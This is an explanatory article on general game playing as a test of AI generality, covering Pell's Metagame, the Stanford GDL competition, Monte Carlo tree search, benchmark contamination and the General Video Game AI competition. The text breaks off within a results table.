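# General game playing as a measure of generality in AI systems

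## What general game playing is and what it was meant to test

General game playing (GGP) is a branch of AI research that studies programs able to play games their designers did not prepare them for. In the original form of the task, the program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before play begins and must play well without human help. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the goal as skilful play across a wide variety of games from the rules alone. Stanford University has organised an international competition of this kind since 2005. In some newer tests, the program is not given the rules and has to discover them by playing.

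General game playing grew out of dissatisfaction with chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers. The *AAAI'08 Tutorial* (2008) on general game playing added that it could not play tic-tac-toe either. Deep Blue's engineers had decided in advance which features of a chess position matter and how much, and the machine mostly contributed speed. Its victory therefore showed more about its programmers' intelligence than about its own. If nobody knows the game beforehand, the program has to analyse it because the programmers cannot. Such a test is meant to measure generality, which is the breadth of tasks on which a system succeeds, as distinct from how well it does on any one of them.

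### What counts as a game

In this literature a game has a fixed number of players and a finite set of states $S$, where a state records everything that matters about the current position. Play starts in one particular state. In each state $s$, every player $i$ has a set of legal moves. All players move at once, and an update function $u$ gives the next state:

$$s' = u(s, m_1, \ldots, m_n)$$

When play reaches a terminal state $s$, each player $i$ receives a payoff $g_i(s)$, which in the Stanford competition is a number from 0 to 100. Games with turns also fit this scheme, because the player who is waiting has one legal move, which does nothing.

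In tic-tac-toe, a state consists of the contents of nine cells and whose turn it is, which gives about 5,000 states. A player who completes a line of three scores 100 and the other scores 0, while a full board without a line gives each player 50. If only the scoring changes, so that whoever completes a line of three loses, the board, legal moves and update function stay the same, but good play is quite different. In the ordinary game, a player wants a fork, two lines that each need one more mark, because the opponent can block only one of them. In the reversed game, a fork is a disadvantage because it leaves two cells that its owner must avoid.

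The first player in the reversed game can always avoid losing by taking the centre and then answering each of the opponent's marks in the cell directly opposite. The first player then cannot complete a line through the centre, because each pair of opposite cells holds one mark from each side. Any other line the first player completed would mirror one the opponent had already completed, which would have ended the game. Preparing for ordinary tic-tac-toe does not teach this strategy, but a program that has the rules of the reversed game can find it in a moment by trying every continuation.

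Chess also fits the definition, but it has more than $10^{40}$ states, too many to write out as a table. Researchers instead use a game description language, a formal language that a program can read or run. Stanford's language, GDL, can describe tic-tac-toe in fewer than 50 lines and chess in several hundred. The basic definition leaves out hidden cards and dice, which later languages added. Video games usually need an even looser model, in which the player sees only observations of the state.

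A program can also receive a game as a forward model, a simulator that takes a state and a move and returns the next state. Kowalski and Szykuła point out in *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* that players in the General Video Game AI competition, a later contest built on arcade-style games, get a forward model but cannot read the rules behind it. In reversed tic-tac-toe, where completing a line loses, a program with only the simulator has to play some simulated matches to the end to discover what a program with the written rules can see at once. A forward model written for the occasion can also be wrong. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which studies language models that write such simulators, includes test cases for a larger tic-tac-toe in which four in a row wins, and one of them checks that play continues after three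 in a row.

### Pitrat's program and Pell's Metagame

The French researcher Jacques Pitrat published a paper on a general game-playing program in 1968. Cazenave (2020), in *Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, calls it the founding paper of the field and the program the first of its kind. Like most early work in the field, the program dealt with chess-like games, which a single formalism could describe. Thirty years later, after chess programs had succeeded, Pitrat was still urging his colleagues to work on general systems instead of chess.

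In *METAGAME*, Pell (1992) gave the argument for making this a competition. He imagined a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unknown game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for each match the program wins against strong opponents. If the game turned out to be chess, the field could advise using the latest version of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. For any other game, it could advise writing a fast search with a good way of judging positions, which the researcher would have to work out alone, or finding a human expert and encoding what the expert knows. Because a person does the analysis in each case, Pell concluded that a program's victories were not evidence that the program, rather than its programmer, was doing anything interesting.

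His remedy was a tournament on unseen games, which a program would generate from a known class. He preferred a generator to human inventors because inventors are unpredictable, and developers would end up guessing at their tastes. With a public generator, developers would know what kind of game to expect but not the specific game. He suggested allowing 24 hours for analysis before play and 20 minutes per game. In *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games*, Pell (1992) built such a generator, which drew board sizes and the movements of pieces from probability distributions. Its class covered most aspects of chess, shogi and checkers. It also allowed reversals of the tic-tac-toe kind, and *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* lists "lose" versions of chess and checkers among the games Pell had translated.

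When the game generator is public, developers can tune their programs to the class of games even though they cannot prepare for the individual game. Pell wanted classes diverse enough to discourage this, but diversity discourages it only to a degree. He also left open whether a brute-force program would beat a more knowledgeable one even on new games. If it did, winning would again be weak evidence of the analysis he cared about. This question became relevant in the Stanford competition, where the largest improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations and concentrating on the promising ones.

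### Four abilities that a new game can test

Metagame and the Stanford competition give programs the complete rules of each game, so they test how well a program turns rules into play. The difficulty comes from the number of positions and the opponent's choices, so a game as small as reversed tic-tac-toe hardly tests a computer.

Hiding the rules makes it a different test. Genesereth and Björnsson foresaw an "inductive" form of general game playing, in which players see example matches and must infer the rules, and beyond it a form in which a player has only sensors, possible actions and a meter showing how well it is doing. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, reserve the term "novel game" for environments whose rules, mechanics or objectives start out unknown, hidden or changing. They describe the player's task in Bayesian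 terms. If $\Omega$ is a candidate model of the game and $e$ is what the player has observed, then

$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega)\,P(\Omega)$$

Suppose a newcomer to reversed tic-tac-toe assigns a probability of 95% to "a line wins" and 5% to "a line loses". A draw doesn't change these probabilities, because both hypotheses predict the same result for a full board with no line. A cautious player who blocks every line may therefore draw many matches without learning the rule, while a player who completes a line on purpose learns it and loses at most one match. A test with hidden rules thus measures exploration as well as play, and a low score may come from a failure at either.

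A program can also reach a high score through long training on the game itself. Ying and colleagues observe that learning systems for Atari games, Go and StarCraft practised for millions or billions of steps in environments that did not change. In such cases, the generality is in the learning procedure. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, give the example of DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that handles more than 150 tasks with one set of settings but learns a separate model and policy for each. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from self-play, which showed that Pell had been wrong to doubt that two beginners could teach each other the game. He had reasoned that neither would know enough to show the other why an advanced pawn is valuable. An AlphaZero trained on chess still has to train afresh before it can play anything else.

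Transfer means using what was learned on some games to do better on a different one. To measure it, a tester has to compare the same learner with and without the earlier experience, because a good score on the new game could come from fast learning alone. Kuhlmann and Stone (2007) built a player that kept a database of past games and could recognise a new game as a variant of an old one, even when its description had been deliberately obscured. The player then adapted its old estimates of which positions were good and used them as a starting point for learning. Adapting them matters because a player that carried its tic-tac-toe estimates over to the reversed game unchanged would start out worse than a novice.

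An agent that does better on an unseen game after training on a variety of game worlds may simply have become good with a keyboard and mouse. Luo and colleagues report that, across 120 training configurations, a greater variety of game worlds helped models in related worlds but did little for them in distant ones. Skill with the interface transferred more widely than knowledge of any particular world.

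### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

These abilities differ largely in what the player brings to the game and how much practice it gets. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes both central to its account of intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks based on his ideas, quotes his definition of a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (what it knows or has built in at the outset), its experience (the data and practice it has had), and how far the test departs from that experience. Under this definition, which Chollet also expressed mathematically, if two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that relied less on priors and practice is more intelligent.

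Three programs that never lose reversed tic-tac-toe when they move first could have gained that skill in different ways. A programmer might have written the mirroring strategy into one, another might have played a million practice matches, and the third might have lost twice and then worked out the strategy. A test that records only results cannot distinguish them. ARC Prize says that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises. This extends Pell's complaint about programmers to training data.

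Controlling for experience is fairly easy when a program starts from nothing, because the tester can count matches or moves. Controlling for priors is harder. People come to tic-tac-toe already knowing about lines, turns and opponents, and a fair comparison has to give the machine something equivalent. Chollet deals with this in his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by stating which priors it assumes and keeping them close to those that humans have innately. When a language model has been trained on a large part of the internet, the tester may know neither its priors nor its experience, since it is hard to tell how many tic-tac-toe variants were described in its training data.

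*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition. It grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. One of its speakers had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The doubt seems fair, since a slow learner may become a superb player, and someone who only wants a good chess opponent has no reason to care how much training it needed. Efficiency matters more when judging how a system will cope with tasks no one has prepared it for, which is what general game playing was meant to test.

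### Keeping the game new

A held-out game is one that the tester keeps from developers and out of training data until the test. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for example, draws on a pool of games that includes 45 variants made by editing rules, and holds 15 games out of training altogether. How much such a test proves depends on what is new in it. Luo and colleagues distinguish between a new map, which usually leaves the rules and controls unchanged, a new mode, which may change the rewards or the rules, and an entirely new game. They cite an agent whose success rate rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one held-out quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on another over the last two stages of its training. Both quests belonged to a game the agent had trained on, with about 1,000 hours of annotated play in the first of those stages, so the gain isn't direct evidence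 of how well it would play unfamiliar games.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test material or something very similar. Reversed tic-tac-toe would be a poor test of a language model because people have written about it for decades. In *TTT-Bench*, Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by inventing three variants of tic-tac-toe. One uses two adjoining grids, another uses the corners of two cubes, and in the third a player wins by placing four stones in a square. They asked models for the best next move in these games and in ordinary tic-tac-toe. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has since been superseded, scored 79.6% on the ordinary game, 83.0% on the double grid and 52.2% on the cubes. The games differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so the gap between scores on an old game and a new one does not by itself measure contamination.

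Even when a game is truly new, the score depends partly on the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment on the dungeon game NetHack in which agents with a ready-made library of coded skills, and no training on the game, got nearly three times as far as agents that had to choose every basic action themselves. The score also depends on whether the game waits while the model thinks. On four game benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat a much smaller model trained on gameplay by about 18 points when the games were paused for thinking. When the games kept running, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped 34.5 points to 17.6, while the smaller model dropped only 4.4 points to 29.5.

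## The Stanford competition: games described in logic

Programs in the Stanford competition received each game as a set of logical sentences in Game Description Language (GDL). GDL represents a state of the game as a list of facts true at that moment, much like the rows of a database. In tic-tac-toe, the fact `cell(2,2,o)` means the middle cell contains an O, and `control(white)` means it is White's turn.

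### Tic-tac-toe in GDL

A few keywords have the same meaning in every game. `role` names the players, `init` lists the facts at the start, `legal` defines the permitted moves, `next` gives the facts of the following state, `terminal` defines when play ends, and `goal` sets the payoffs. `true` refers to the current state, and `does` refers to the moves the players have just chosen. In the extract below, White plays X and Black plays O. The sign `<=` means "if", `&` means "and", `|` means "or", `~` means "not", capital letters are variables, and `b` stands for a blank cell.

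```
role(white)      role(black)
init(cell(1,1,b))     (and so on for the other eight cells)
init(control(white))

legal(P, mark(R,C))  <= true(control(P)) & true(cell(R,C,b))
legal(black, noop)   <= true(control(white))

next(cell(R,C,x))    <= true(cell(R,C,b)) & does(white, mark(R,C))
next(cell(R,C,V))    <= distinct(V,b) & true(cell(R,C,V))
next(cell(R,C,b))    <= true(cell(R,C,b)) & does(P, mark(S,T))
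                        & (distinct(R,S) | distinct(C,T))
next(control(black)) <= true(control(white))

terminal             <= line(x)
goal(white,100)      <= line(x)
goal(black,0)        <= line(x)
```

The full description has matching rules for Black's moves, for a draw, and for what counts as a line.

Suppose White has marks in cells (1,1) and (1,2), Black has marks in (2,2) and (3,1), the other five cells are blank, and it is White's turn. Ten facts describe this state, one for each of the nine cells and one for the turn. White wants to mark (1,3). The first `legal` rule permits this, because `cell(1,3,b)` and `control(white)` are both true. Black's only legal move is `noop`, which does nothing.

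The program now works out the next state from the `next` rules. The first yields `cell(1,3,x)`. The second preserves every existing mark, which gives `cell(1,1,x)`, `cell(1,2,x)`, `cell(2,2,o)` and `cell(3,1,o)`. The third preserves each blank cell whose row or column differs from that of the cell just marked, so (2,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,3) stay blank. The last yields `control(black)`, which again brings the total to ten facts. Anything the rules do not yield counts as false, so `cell(1,3,b)` and `control(white)` are no longer true. The top row now holds three Xs, so `line(x)` is true, the game is over, and White scores 100.

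An author can reverse the game, so that a line loses, just by swapping `line(x)` and `line(o)` in the four `goal` rules for wins and losses. GDL doesn't assume that things stay as they are, so an author who forgot the second `next` rule would have written a game in which marks vanish after one turn. The language also has no built-in boards, pieces or arithmetic. Kowalski and Szykuła explain that each description has to define these from scratch, which keeps the language free of knowledge about particular games and gives researchers a reason to find ways for programs to infer it. If an organiser replaced `cell` with a nonsense word throughout, a program would still be playing the same game.

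### A match and a tournament

A program called the game manager ran each match. It sent every player a start message containing the match's name, the player's role, the rules in GDL and two time limits. The start clock set how long the player could study the rules before the first move, and the play clock set how long it had for each move. A small game might have a start clock of 90 seconds and a play clock of 30. After each step, the manager sent every player the others' moves, and each player computed the new state itself. If a player missed the deadline, the manager chose an arbitrary legal move for it.

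The competition usually took place at AAAI or IJCAI, two large AI conferences, and for most of its history carried a prize of $10,000. Genesereth and Björnsson give the usual number of entries as 10 to 15 a year; in 2012, 11 teams from six countries took part. The preliminary round was open to all and included single-player puzzles as well as games for two or more players. The best eight programs advanced to on-site playoffs, where two programs typically played three different two-player games in each match. In the years just before 2013, a program that lost one match got a second chance in a losers' bracket.

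Pell had wanted a computer program to generate the games, but Stanford's organisers composed and selected theirs by hand. Many were variants of familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. Some had a hidden structure that a program could exploit. In Hodgepodge, each move combines a move in each of two unrelated games, for example chess and Othello. If the two games offer $a$ and $b$ moves per turn, a program that treats them as one game faces $(ab)^n$ positions after $n$ steps, while a program that separates them faces only $a^n + b^n$. With ten moves per turn in each game, that is 100 million positions against 20,000 after four steps. Researchers had published methods for finding such divisions by 2009, but according to Genesereth and Björnsson, no one had used them effectively in the competition by 2013.

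### From general heuristics to simulation

A program can't search a large game to the end, so it needs a way to judge unfinished positions. A chess programmer can write in advance that a queen is worth more than a pawn. The first generation of general players instead used heuristics meant to apply to any game. Mobility counts a player's legal moves, on the theory that having more options is better. Inverse mobility favours positions that leave the opponent few moves, and goal proximity measures how closely a position resembles a winning one. *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006) describes an early player that built its heuristics automatically from the rules.

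No single heuristic works in every game, so some players tried to learn which ones mattered in the game they were playing. Jim Clune's Cluneplayer spent the start clock playing practice games and used the results to give each heuristic a weight. It won the first competition in 2005. The final game of the 2006 competition was a variant of checkers in which a player who can capture must do so. Cluneplayer gave a heavy weight to restricting its opponent's choices, and the surest way to do that was to offer a piece and force a capture. It gave away piece after piece, mostly without being able to recapture, and lost to Fluxplayer.

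Cluneplayer had worked as its designer intended. It had analysed an unfamiliar game, estimated what mattered and played accordingly. The estimate was wrong because it relied on a correlation, found in a few minutes of practice, that did not hold once the program chose moves to exploit it. A human beginner would probably have noticed after losing two or three pieces, but Cluneplayer fixed its weights before play began and could not revise them.

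CadiaPlayer, by Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson of Reykjavik University, avoided the problem by doing without such judgements. It used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which estimates the value of a position by playing many simulated games from it to the end. Świechowski, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Advances in General Game Playing*, divide each round of the search into four steps:

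1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the part of the game tree it has already stored, choosing a move at each position according to past results.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position it has not stored, it adds that position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there it plays random moves for all players until the game ends.
4. **Back-propagation.** It reads off the final payoffs and uses them to update the averages for every position and move it passed through on the way.

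The program repeats these steps until its time runs out and then plays the move that looks best.

Most of the intelligence is in the selection step. A program that always picked the move with the best average so far might abandon a good move after two unlucky simulations, while one that divided its time equally would waste most of it on bad moves. The usual compromise is a formula called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In state $s$, the program selects the move

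$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} \left\{ Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} \right\}$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of available moves, $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the move there, and $C$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with few trials. It shrinks as the program tries a move and grows slowly while the program neglects it.

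Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has averaged 0.6 over 50 visits, move B has averaged 0.5 over 10, and the remaining 40 visits went to moves that are clearly worse. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C = 1$, the totals are

$$A: \; 0.6 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{50}} \approx 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90$$

$$B: \; 0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{10}} \approx 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18$$

The program therefore tries B next, even though A has done better so far, because ten simulations are too few to rule B out. B's bonus falls with each visit, so if B keeps averaging 0.5, the program switches back to A after 19 more simulations. If $C$ were below about 0.27, the program would have chosen A instead of B.

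Over a whole search, the formula distributes simulations very unevenly. Warsaw University of Technology's *General Game Playing* shows the statistics of one search in a game where players drop pieces into columns. Three moves with a perfect average score of 100 received more than 2.5 million simulations each, while a move that averaged 26.3 received 259.

Monte Carlo search suits unfamiliar games because it needs only the ability to simulate play and read the result. It works in reversed tic-tac-toe without adjustment, since simulations in which the player completes a line return a payoff of 0 and the search then favors other moves. It can also return a move whenever it is stopped, which is useful under a play clock, and it is easy to divide among several processors. In *General Game Playing*, written almost two decades after the first competition, Genesereth credits the method with changing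 general players "from curiosities to programs capable of serious play".

Search based on random simulations also has weaknesses. Random play may never finish a game like chess unless the rules cap its length, whereas in Connect Four or Othello the board fills up and every simulation soon produces a result. Świechowski and colleagues also describe "optimistic moves", which win quickly unless the opponent finds the one good reply. Random opponents rarely find it, so the move looks excellent until the search has run long enough to discover that reply, which a short search may not do in time.

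CadiaPlayer's developers reduced some of these problems by making the simulations less random. One technique keeps a table of how well each move has done across all simulations, regardless of the position, and chooses moves with better records more often. Another, called RAVE and borrowed from computer Go, credits a move in the tree whenever the same move occurs later in a simulation. RAVE improved results in eight of nine test games but failed in Skirmish, a chess-like game.

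### The champions

The competition ran from 2005 to 2016, and eight programs won it.

| Program | Years won | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cluneplayer | 2005 | Jim Clune |
| Fluxplayer | 2006 | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher |
| CadiaPlayer | 2007, 2008, 2012 | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| Ary | 2009, 2010 | Jean Méhat, Tristan Cazenave |
| TurboTurtle | 2011, 2013 | Sam Schreiber |
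| Sancho | 2014 | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose |
| Galvanise | 2015 | Richard Emslie |
| WoodStock | 2016 | Éric Piette |

The first two champions relied on heuristics, and simulation-based players won the next three titles. Stanford ACM's *General Game Playing*, a set of slides by TurboTurtle's author that covers the winners up to 2009, still called it unclear which approach would prevail. In 2013, Genesereth and Björnsson reported that almost every general player used some version of MCTS and that then-current programs easily beat the early ones.

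The organisers also staged demonstration matches between the champion program and a human. The human won the first match, and the program won every later one through 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty. These matches are weak evidence of how the programs compared with people, because each involved a single volunteer and no one measured how a range of people, experienced or not, would have done on the same games with the same time to think.

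### What winning measured

A title showed that a program had beaten the other entrants that year, on a small number of games. If a finalist has a 60% chance of winning any single game against any opponent, it will win a best-of-three match about 65% of the time. To take the title from a field of eight, it has to win three such matches in a row, which it will do only 27% of the time. One championship is therefore weak evidence about which program was best, though CadiaPlayer's three titles and the field's wholesale move to its method are somewhat stronger evidence.

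The programs also competed on unequal terms. The rules allowed any programming language and any hardware, since each player ran on its developers' own machines and communicated with the manager over the internet. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* describes the competitors as running on standard laptops, but Kowalski and Szykuła recall games between a single laptop and a cluster of computers. They add that players usually sent their moves a few seconds early in case the network was slow. When the play clock was 15 to 30 seconds, a team far from the server lost a noticeable part of its thinking time.

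Speed mattered even more once everyone used simulation, because a player's estimates improve with the number of games it can simulate, and each step of a simulation requires a derivation like the one above for tic-tac-toe. Early players passed the rules to an interpreter for Prolog, a logic programming language. According to the Australian National University (ANU), the resulting engines were several orders of magnitude slower than engines built for one kind of game. Much of the research on general game playing therefore went into faster reasoning. Some groups translated GDL into C++ or other compiled languages. Others turned the rules into a propositional network, a circuit in which each wire shows whether one fact is true.

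Kowalski and Szykuła compare figures in which a general-purpose GDL reasoner simulated 0.06 random games of chess per second and a propositional network simulated 45. The two measurements come from different computers, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. On a 30-second play clock, the propositional network would finish 1,350 games before each move, while the general-purpose reasoner would finish about two, too few for MCTS to do much better than guessing.

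How well a program played a game could also depend on how its rules were written. In Amazons, a player moves a queen and then shoots an arrow that blocks a square. A GDL version that treats this as one move ran at 4 simulated games per second, and a version that splits it into two steps ran at 365. At the slower rate, a program would complete 120 simulations in half a minute, too few to try each of White's 2,176 possible opening moves even once.

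Whether this counts against the competition depends on what one wanted from it. A fast reasoner helps in every game, so it contributes to generality. But programmers built it beforehand, and the original complaint about Deep Blue was that programmers had already done the interesting work. Pell had left open whether brute force would beat knowledge even on new games. In this competition it largely did, since a program that knew almost nothing about a game and simulated it thousands of times generally beat one that tried to work out what mattered.

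The result could have been different in games where prior knowledge helps. Kowalski and Szykuła describe a test on four chess-like games in which a basic search program played against two advanced GDL players, including Sancho, the 2014 champion. The basic program came from a much narrower system, Simplified Boardgames, whose language explicitly describes a board with pieces. It had learned the value of each piece, and it won many of the tests easily. The GDL players received the same games as bare logic, from which they could not readily identify pieces to value. The three programs ran on different machines, so the exact margins mean little, but the basic program did beat Sancho.

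Outside the competition, researchers never agreed on a common set of test games that might have let them compare their programs. Kowalski and Szykuła reviewed nine studies of faster GDL reasoning and found that tic-tac-toe was the only game tested in all of them. Researchers rarely compared their programs directly with anyone else's, partly because much of the code was unpublished and other people's players were hard to run. In one of the few direct comparisons, a system called Toss played Fluxplayer at four games, on unspecified hardware. Each won one game clearly, and the other two ended in ties. These results didn't show how general either program was, or whether one was more general than the other.

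### Learning and transfer

The champions did very little that would count as learning across games. Thielscher, in *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education*, calls learning the natural core of the subject and is surprised that learning methods did not dominate. He blames the difficulty of the problem and the format of the competition. Programs typically had about ten minutes with a new game, and games were rarely repeated, so developers gained little by building programs that stored what they learned from earlier games.

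A few researchers studied transfer anyway. In *General Game Learning using Knowledge Transfer* (2007), Bikramjit Banerjee and Peter Stone looked for features shared by games with very different boards and pieces. In many such games, a player can face a position where one move wins at once, or where every move lets the opponent win. Their program therefore described a position by the shape of the game tree just ahead of it, not by what was on the board. It learned the value of each shape in one game and used those values as its starting point in the next. It learned better strategies, and learned them faster, than the same kind of learner starting from nothing.

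Kuhlmann and Stone's player, which recognised a new game as a variant of an old one, compared the structure of the rules themselves. This let it carry over much more detailed knowledge than Banerjee and Stone's method, but only between closely related games. Banerjee and Stone's values applied more widely because they were less specific. Knowing that it is good to have two ways to win helps in almost any game, but is far from enough to play one well. Both experiments used games that the researchers had picked for the purpose, and neither approach produced a champion. The experiments show that transfer between GDL games is possible, but not how much a program would gain over a long and varied series of games, which is closer to what people mean when they call someone good at games.

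DeepMind's AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network that learns, by playing against itself, which moves to consider and how good a position is. Adrian Goldwaser and Michael Thielscher adapted this method to GDL in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (2020). AlphaZero was limited to games between two players who take turns and have exactly opposed interests. Their version removed these restrictions, since GDL games may have several players, simultaneous moves and outcomes in which everyone does well. They found it competitive in several games.

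This program trained a new network for each game from the rules alone. In that respect it fit the idea of general game playing, because no one had to prepare it for a particular game. But training took much longer than a ten-minute start clock would have allowed, and what the program learned in one game did not help it in the next. A start clock of several days might well have favoured such programs over MCTS. The length of the clock partly determines which kind of generality a competition rewards, and Stanford's short clock rewarded methods that need no preparation.

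### After the competition

The last competition took place in 2016. By then it had largely served its purpose of drawing researchers to the subject, and GDL was losing its appeal. In *Regular Games*, Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to the amount of computation that logical reasoning required and the length of the descriptions. Each description had to define everything from scratch, so a complicated game needed many rules, and more rules made it run more slowly. An extension called GDL-II, which added dice and hidden information, made both problems worse. Genesereth and Björnsson had also acknowledged in 2013 that the technology was not yet widely used outside general game playing. Researchers have since returned to GDL for experiments with language models.

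Several groups designed replacements. Ludii, whose developers include Éric Piette, the last Stanford champion, is meant to cover every traditional strategy game in recorded history. Its language has thousands of keywords for common game elements, such as boards and ways of capturing, so descriptions are short and the developers can optimise each element separately. It has also helped archaeologists. A team that included Ludii's developers simulated many possible rule sets for an unidentified Roman game board and concluded in 2026 that the game was most likely one in which two players try to block each other.

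Regular Boardgames, from the University of Wrocław, has very few built-in concepts, like GDL, but it writes a game's possible sequences of play as a regular expression, a kind of pattern that computers process quickly, and compiles the result to C++. Ludii's developers published a comparison in which their system ran faster in nine of eleven games. Kowalski and Szykuła, who helped create Regular Boardgames, tried to reproduce it and found that only five of the study's 14 games had fully equivalent rules in both systems. In Arimaa, Ludii had appeared to be thousands of times faster, at 714 simulated games per second against 0.11. With a version of the rules that split each turn into smaller steps, Regular Boardgames reached 666 games per second and Ludii 446.

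In the Wrocław group's rerun, their own system was faster in nine of the eleven games, although the group could not match the rules exactly in every game. Both teams had an interest in the outcome, but Ludii's developers later corrected some of the problems and reached conclusions that mostly agreed with the rerun. The dispute was only about speed, which is much easier to measure than skill, yet two expert groups got opposite results because they had not checked that they were timing the same games.

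The Wrocław group's newest language, Regular Games, represents the rules as a finite automaton, a network of nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a small action, such as checking whether a cell is empty or placing a mark, and a player's move is a path through the network that ends when the turn passes to someone else. To mark a cell in tic-tac-toe, the program changes only that cell, whereas a program using GDL has to derive all nine again. The language also covers chance and hidden information. Its designers report that it typically runs 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii, and they have written a translator from Regular Boardgames and an experimental one from GDL.

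Other researchers have given up special languages. In systems such as OpenSpiel, programmers write each game in ordinary code with a common interface, through which any player can get the legal moves and try them out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who need to run games millions of times, have adopted this approach. A player in such a system can simulate the game as fast as the code allows, but it has no set of rules to read.

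## The General Video Game AI competition: arcade games not seen before

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) brought general game playing to arcade games in 2014. Programs were not given the rules and had 40 milliseconds to choose each move, whereas players in Stanford's competition often had 15 to 30 seconds. The organisers wanted an alternative to contests on single video games, which tended to reward engineering for one game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated car racing contest that ran for more than five years, in which the entries became faster but contained more and more code that was useful only for that game. After a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Bates Congdon, Ebner and colleagues proposed a contest on many video games, which they also saw as a challenge in applying existing knowledge to new games.

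### Games written in VGDL

Such a contest needs a steady supply of new games, so the workshop's participants also proposed a Video Game Description Language (VGDL). Schaul (2013) built the first working version and presented it in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*. A VGDL game consists of objects, called sprites, on a two-dimensional grid, and most events occur when two sprites touch. The description below adapts Schaul's example, a dungeon game modelled on The Legend of Zelda. The text after each `#` is a comment.

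```
SpriteSet
    door    > Immovable
    key     > Immovable
    sword   > Flicker limit=5 singleton=True     # appears briefly, one at a time
    avatar  > ShootAvatar stype=sword            # the player, who can use the sword
        nokey   >                                # the player's two forms
        withkey >
    monster > RandomNPC cooldown=4               # moves at random, every fourth step

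InteractionSet
    avatar wall     > stepBack                   # walls stop the player
    monster wall    > stepBack                   # and the monsters
    nokey door      > stepBack                   # the door is shut without the key
    key avatar      > killSprite                 # the key disappears when touched
    nokey key       > transformTo stype=withkey  # and the player now has it
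    monster sword   > killSprite
    avatar monster  > killSprite
    door withkey    > killSprite

TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=door   win=True          # no door left: the player wins
    SpriteCounter stype=avatar win=False         # no player left: the player loses
```

In each interaction, the effect applies to the sprite named first. When a player without the key touches the key, the key vanishes and `nokey` becomes `withkey`. The door then disappears on contact instead of pushing the player back, which brings the number of doors to zero and wins the game. If an author swapped the two names in `avatar monster > killSprite`, the player would destroy monsters by walking into them, and a program that had learned to run away from monsters would do so needlessly.

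A separate text file describes each level. In this small example, `w` is a wall, `A` the player, `+` the key, `1` a monster and `D` the door.

```
wwwwwwww
wA  w +w
w     1w
w  ww  w
w     Dw
wwwwwwww
```

Stanford's GDL has no built-in boards or pieces, but VGDL comes with ready-made parts, such as missiles, random walkers and objects that chase the player. These parts keep descriptions short (none of Schaul's example games needed more than 40 lines) but restrict what authors can express. Perez-Liebana, in *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, counts 140 single-player and 60 two-player games by July 2019. He adds that Tetris, in which the player does not control a fixed character, is hard to write in VGDL, and that few VGDL games are much fun for people. Because all the games draw on the same parts, a programmer may already be familiar with most of what appears in a game the program has never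 seen.

### The first contest

Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues describe the first edition in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*. The organisers divided 30 games, each with five levels, into training, validation and test sets of ten games each. Entrants had the training games on their own computers. They could submit a program and see its score on the validation games, but they could not see the games themselves. The organisers ranked the programs by their results on the test set, which nobody could try a program on before the deadline. They distributed features such as scoring systems and kinds of enemy evenly among the sets, so the test games contained no feature that was absent from the other two sets.

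In the planning track, each program could try out moves in a forward model. It also received the score, the available moves and the position of each visible sprite, with a number in place of the sprite's name. It had one second to prepare. If it took 40 to 50 milliseconds to choose a move, it did nothing on that turn, and if it took longer, the organisers disqualified it from that run.

Each program played 500 runs, ten on each test level. For each game, the organisers ranked programs by wins, then by score and time, and awarded points on the Formula 1 scale, from 25 for first place down to 1 for tenth. The table shows the win rates of five of the 18 programs.

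| Program | Training | Validation | Hidden test | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 80% | 48% | 51% | 1 |
| JinJerry | 66% | 28% | 43% | 2 |
| Organisers' MCTS | 54% | 22% | 32% | 3 |
| IdealStandard | 26% | 24% | 27% | 13 |
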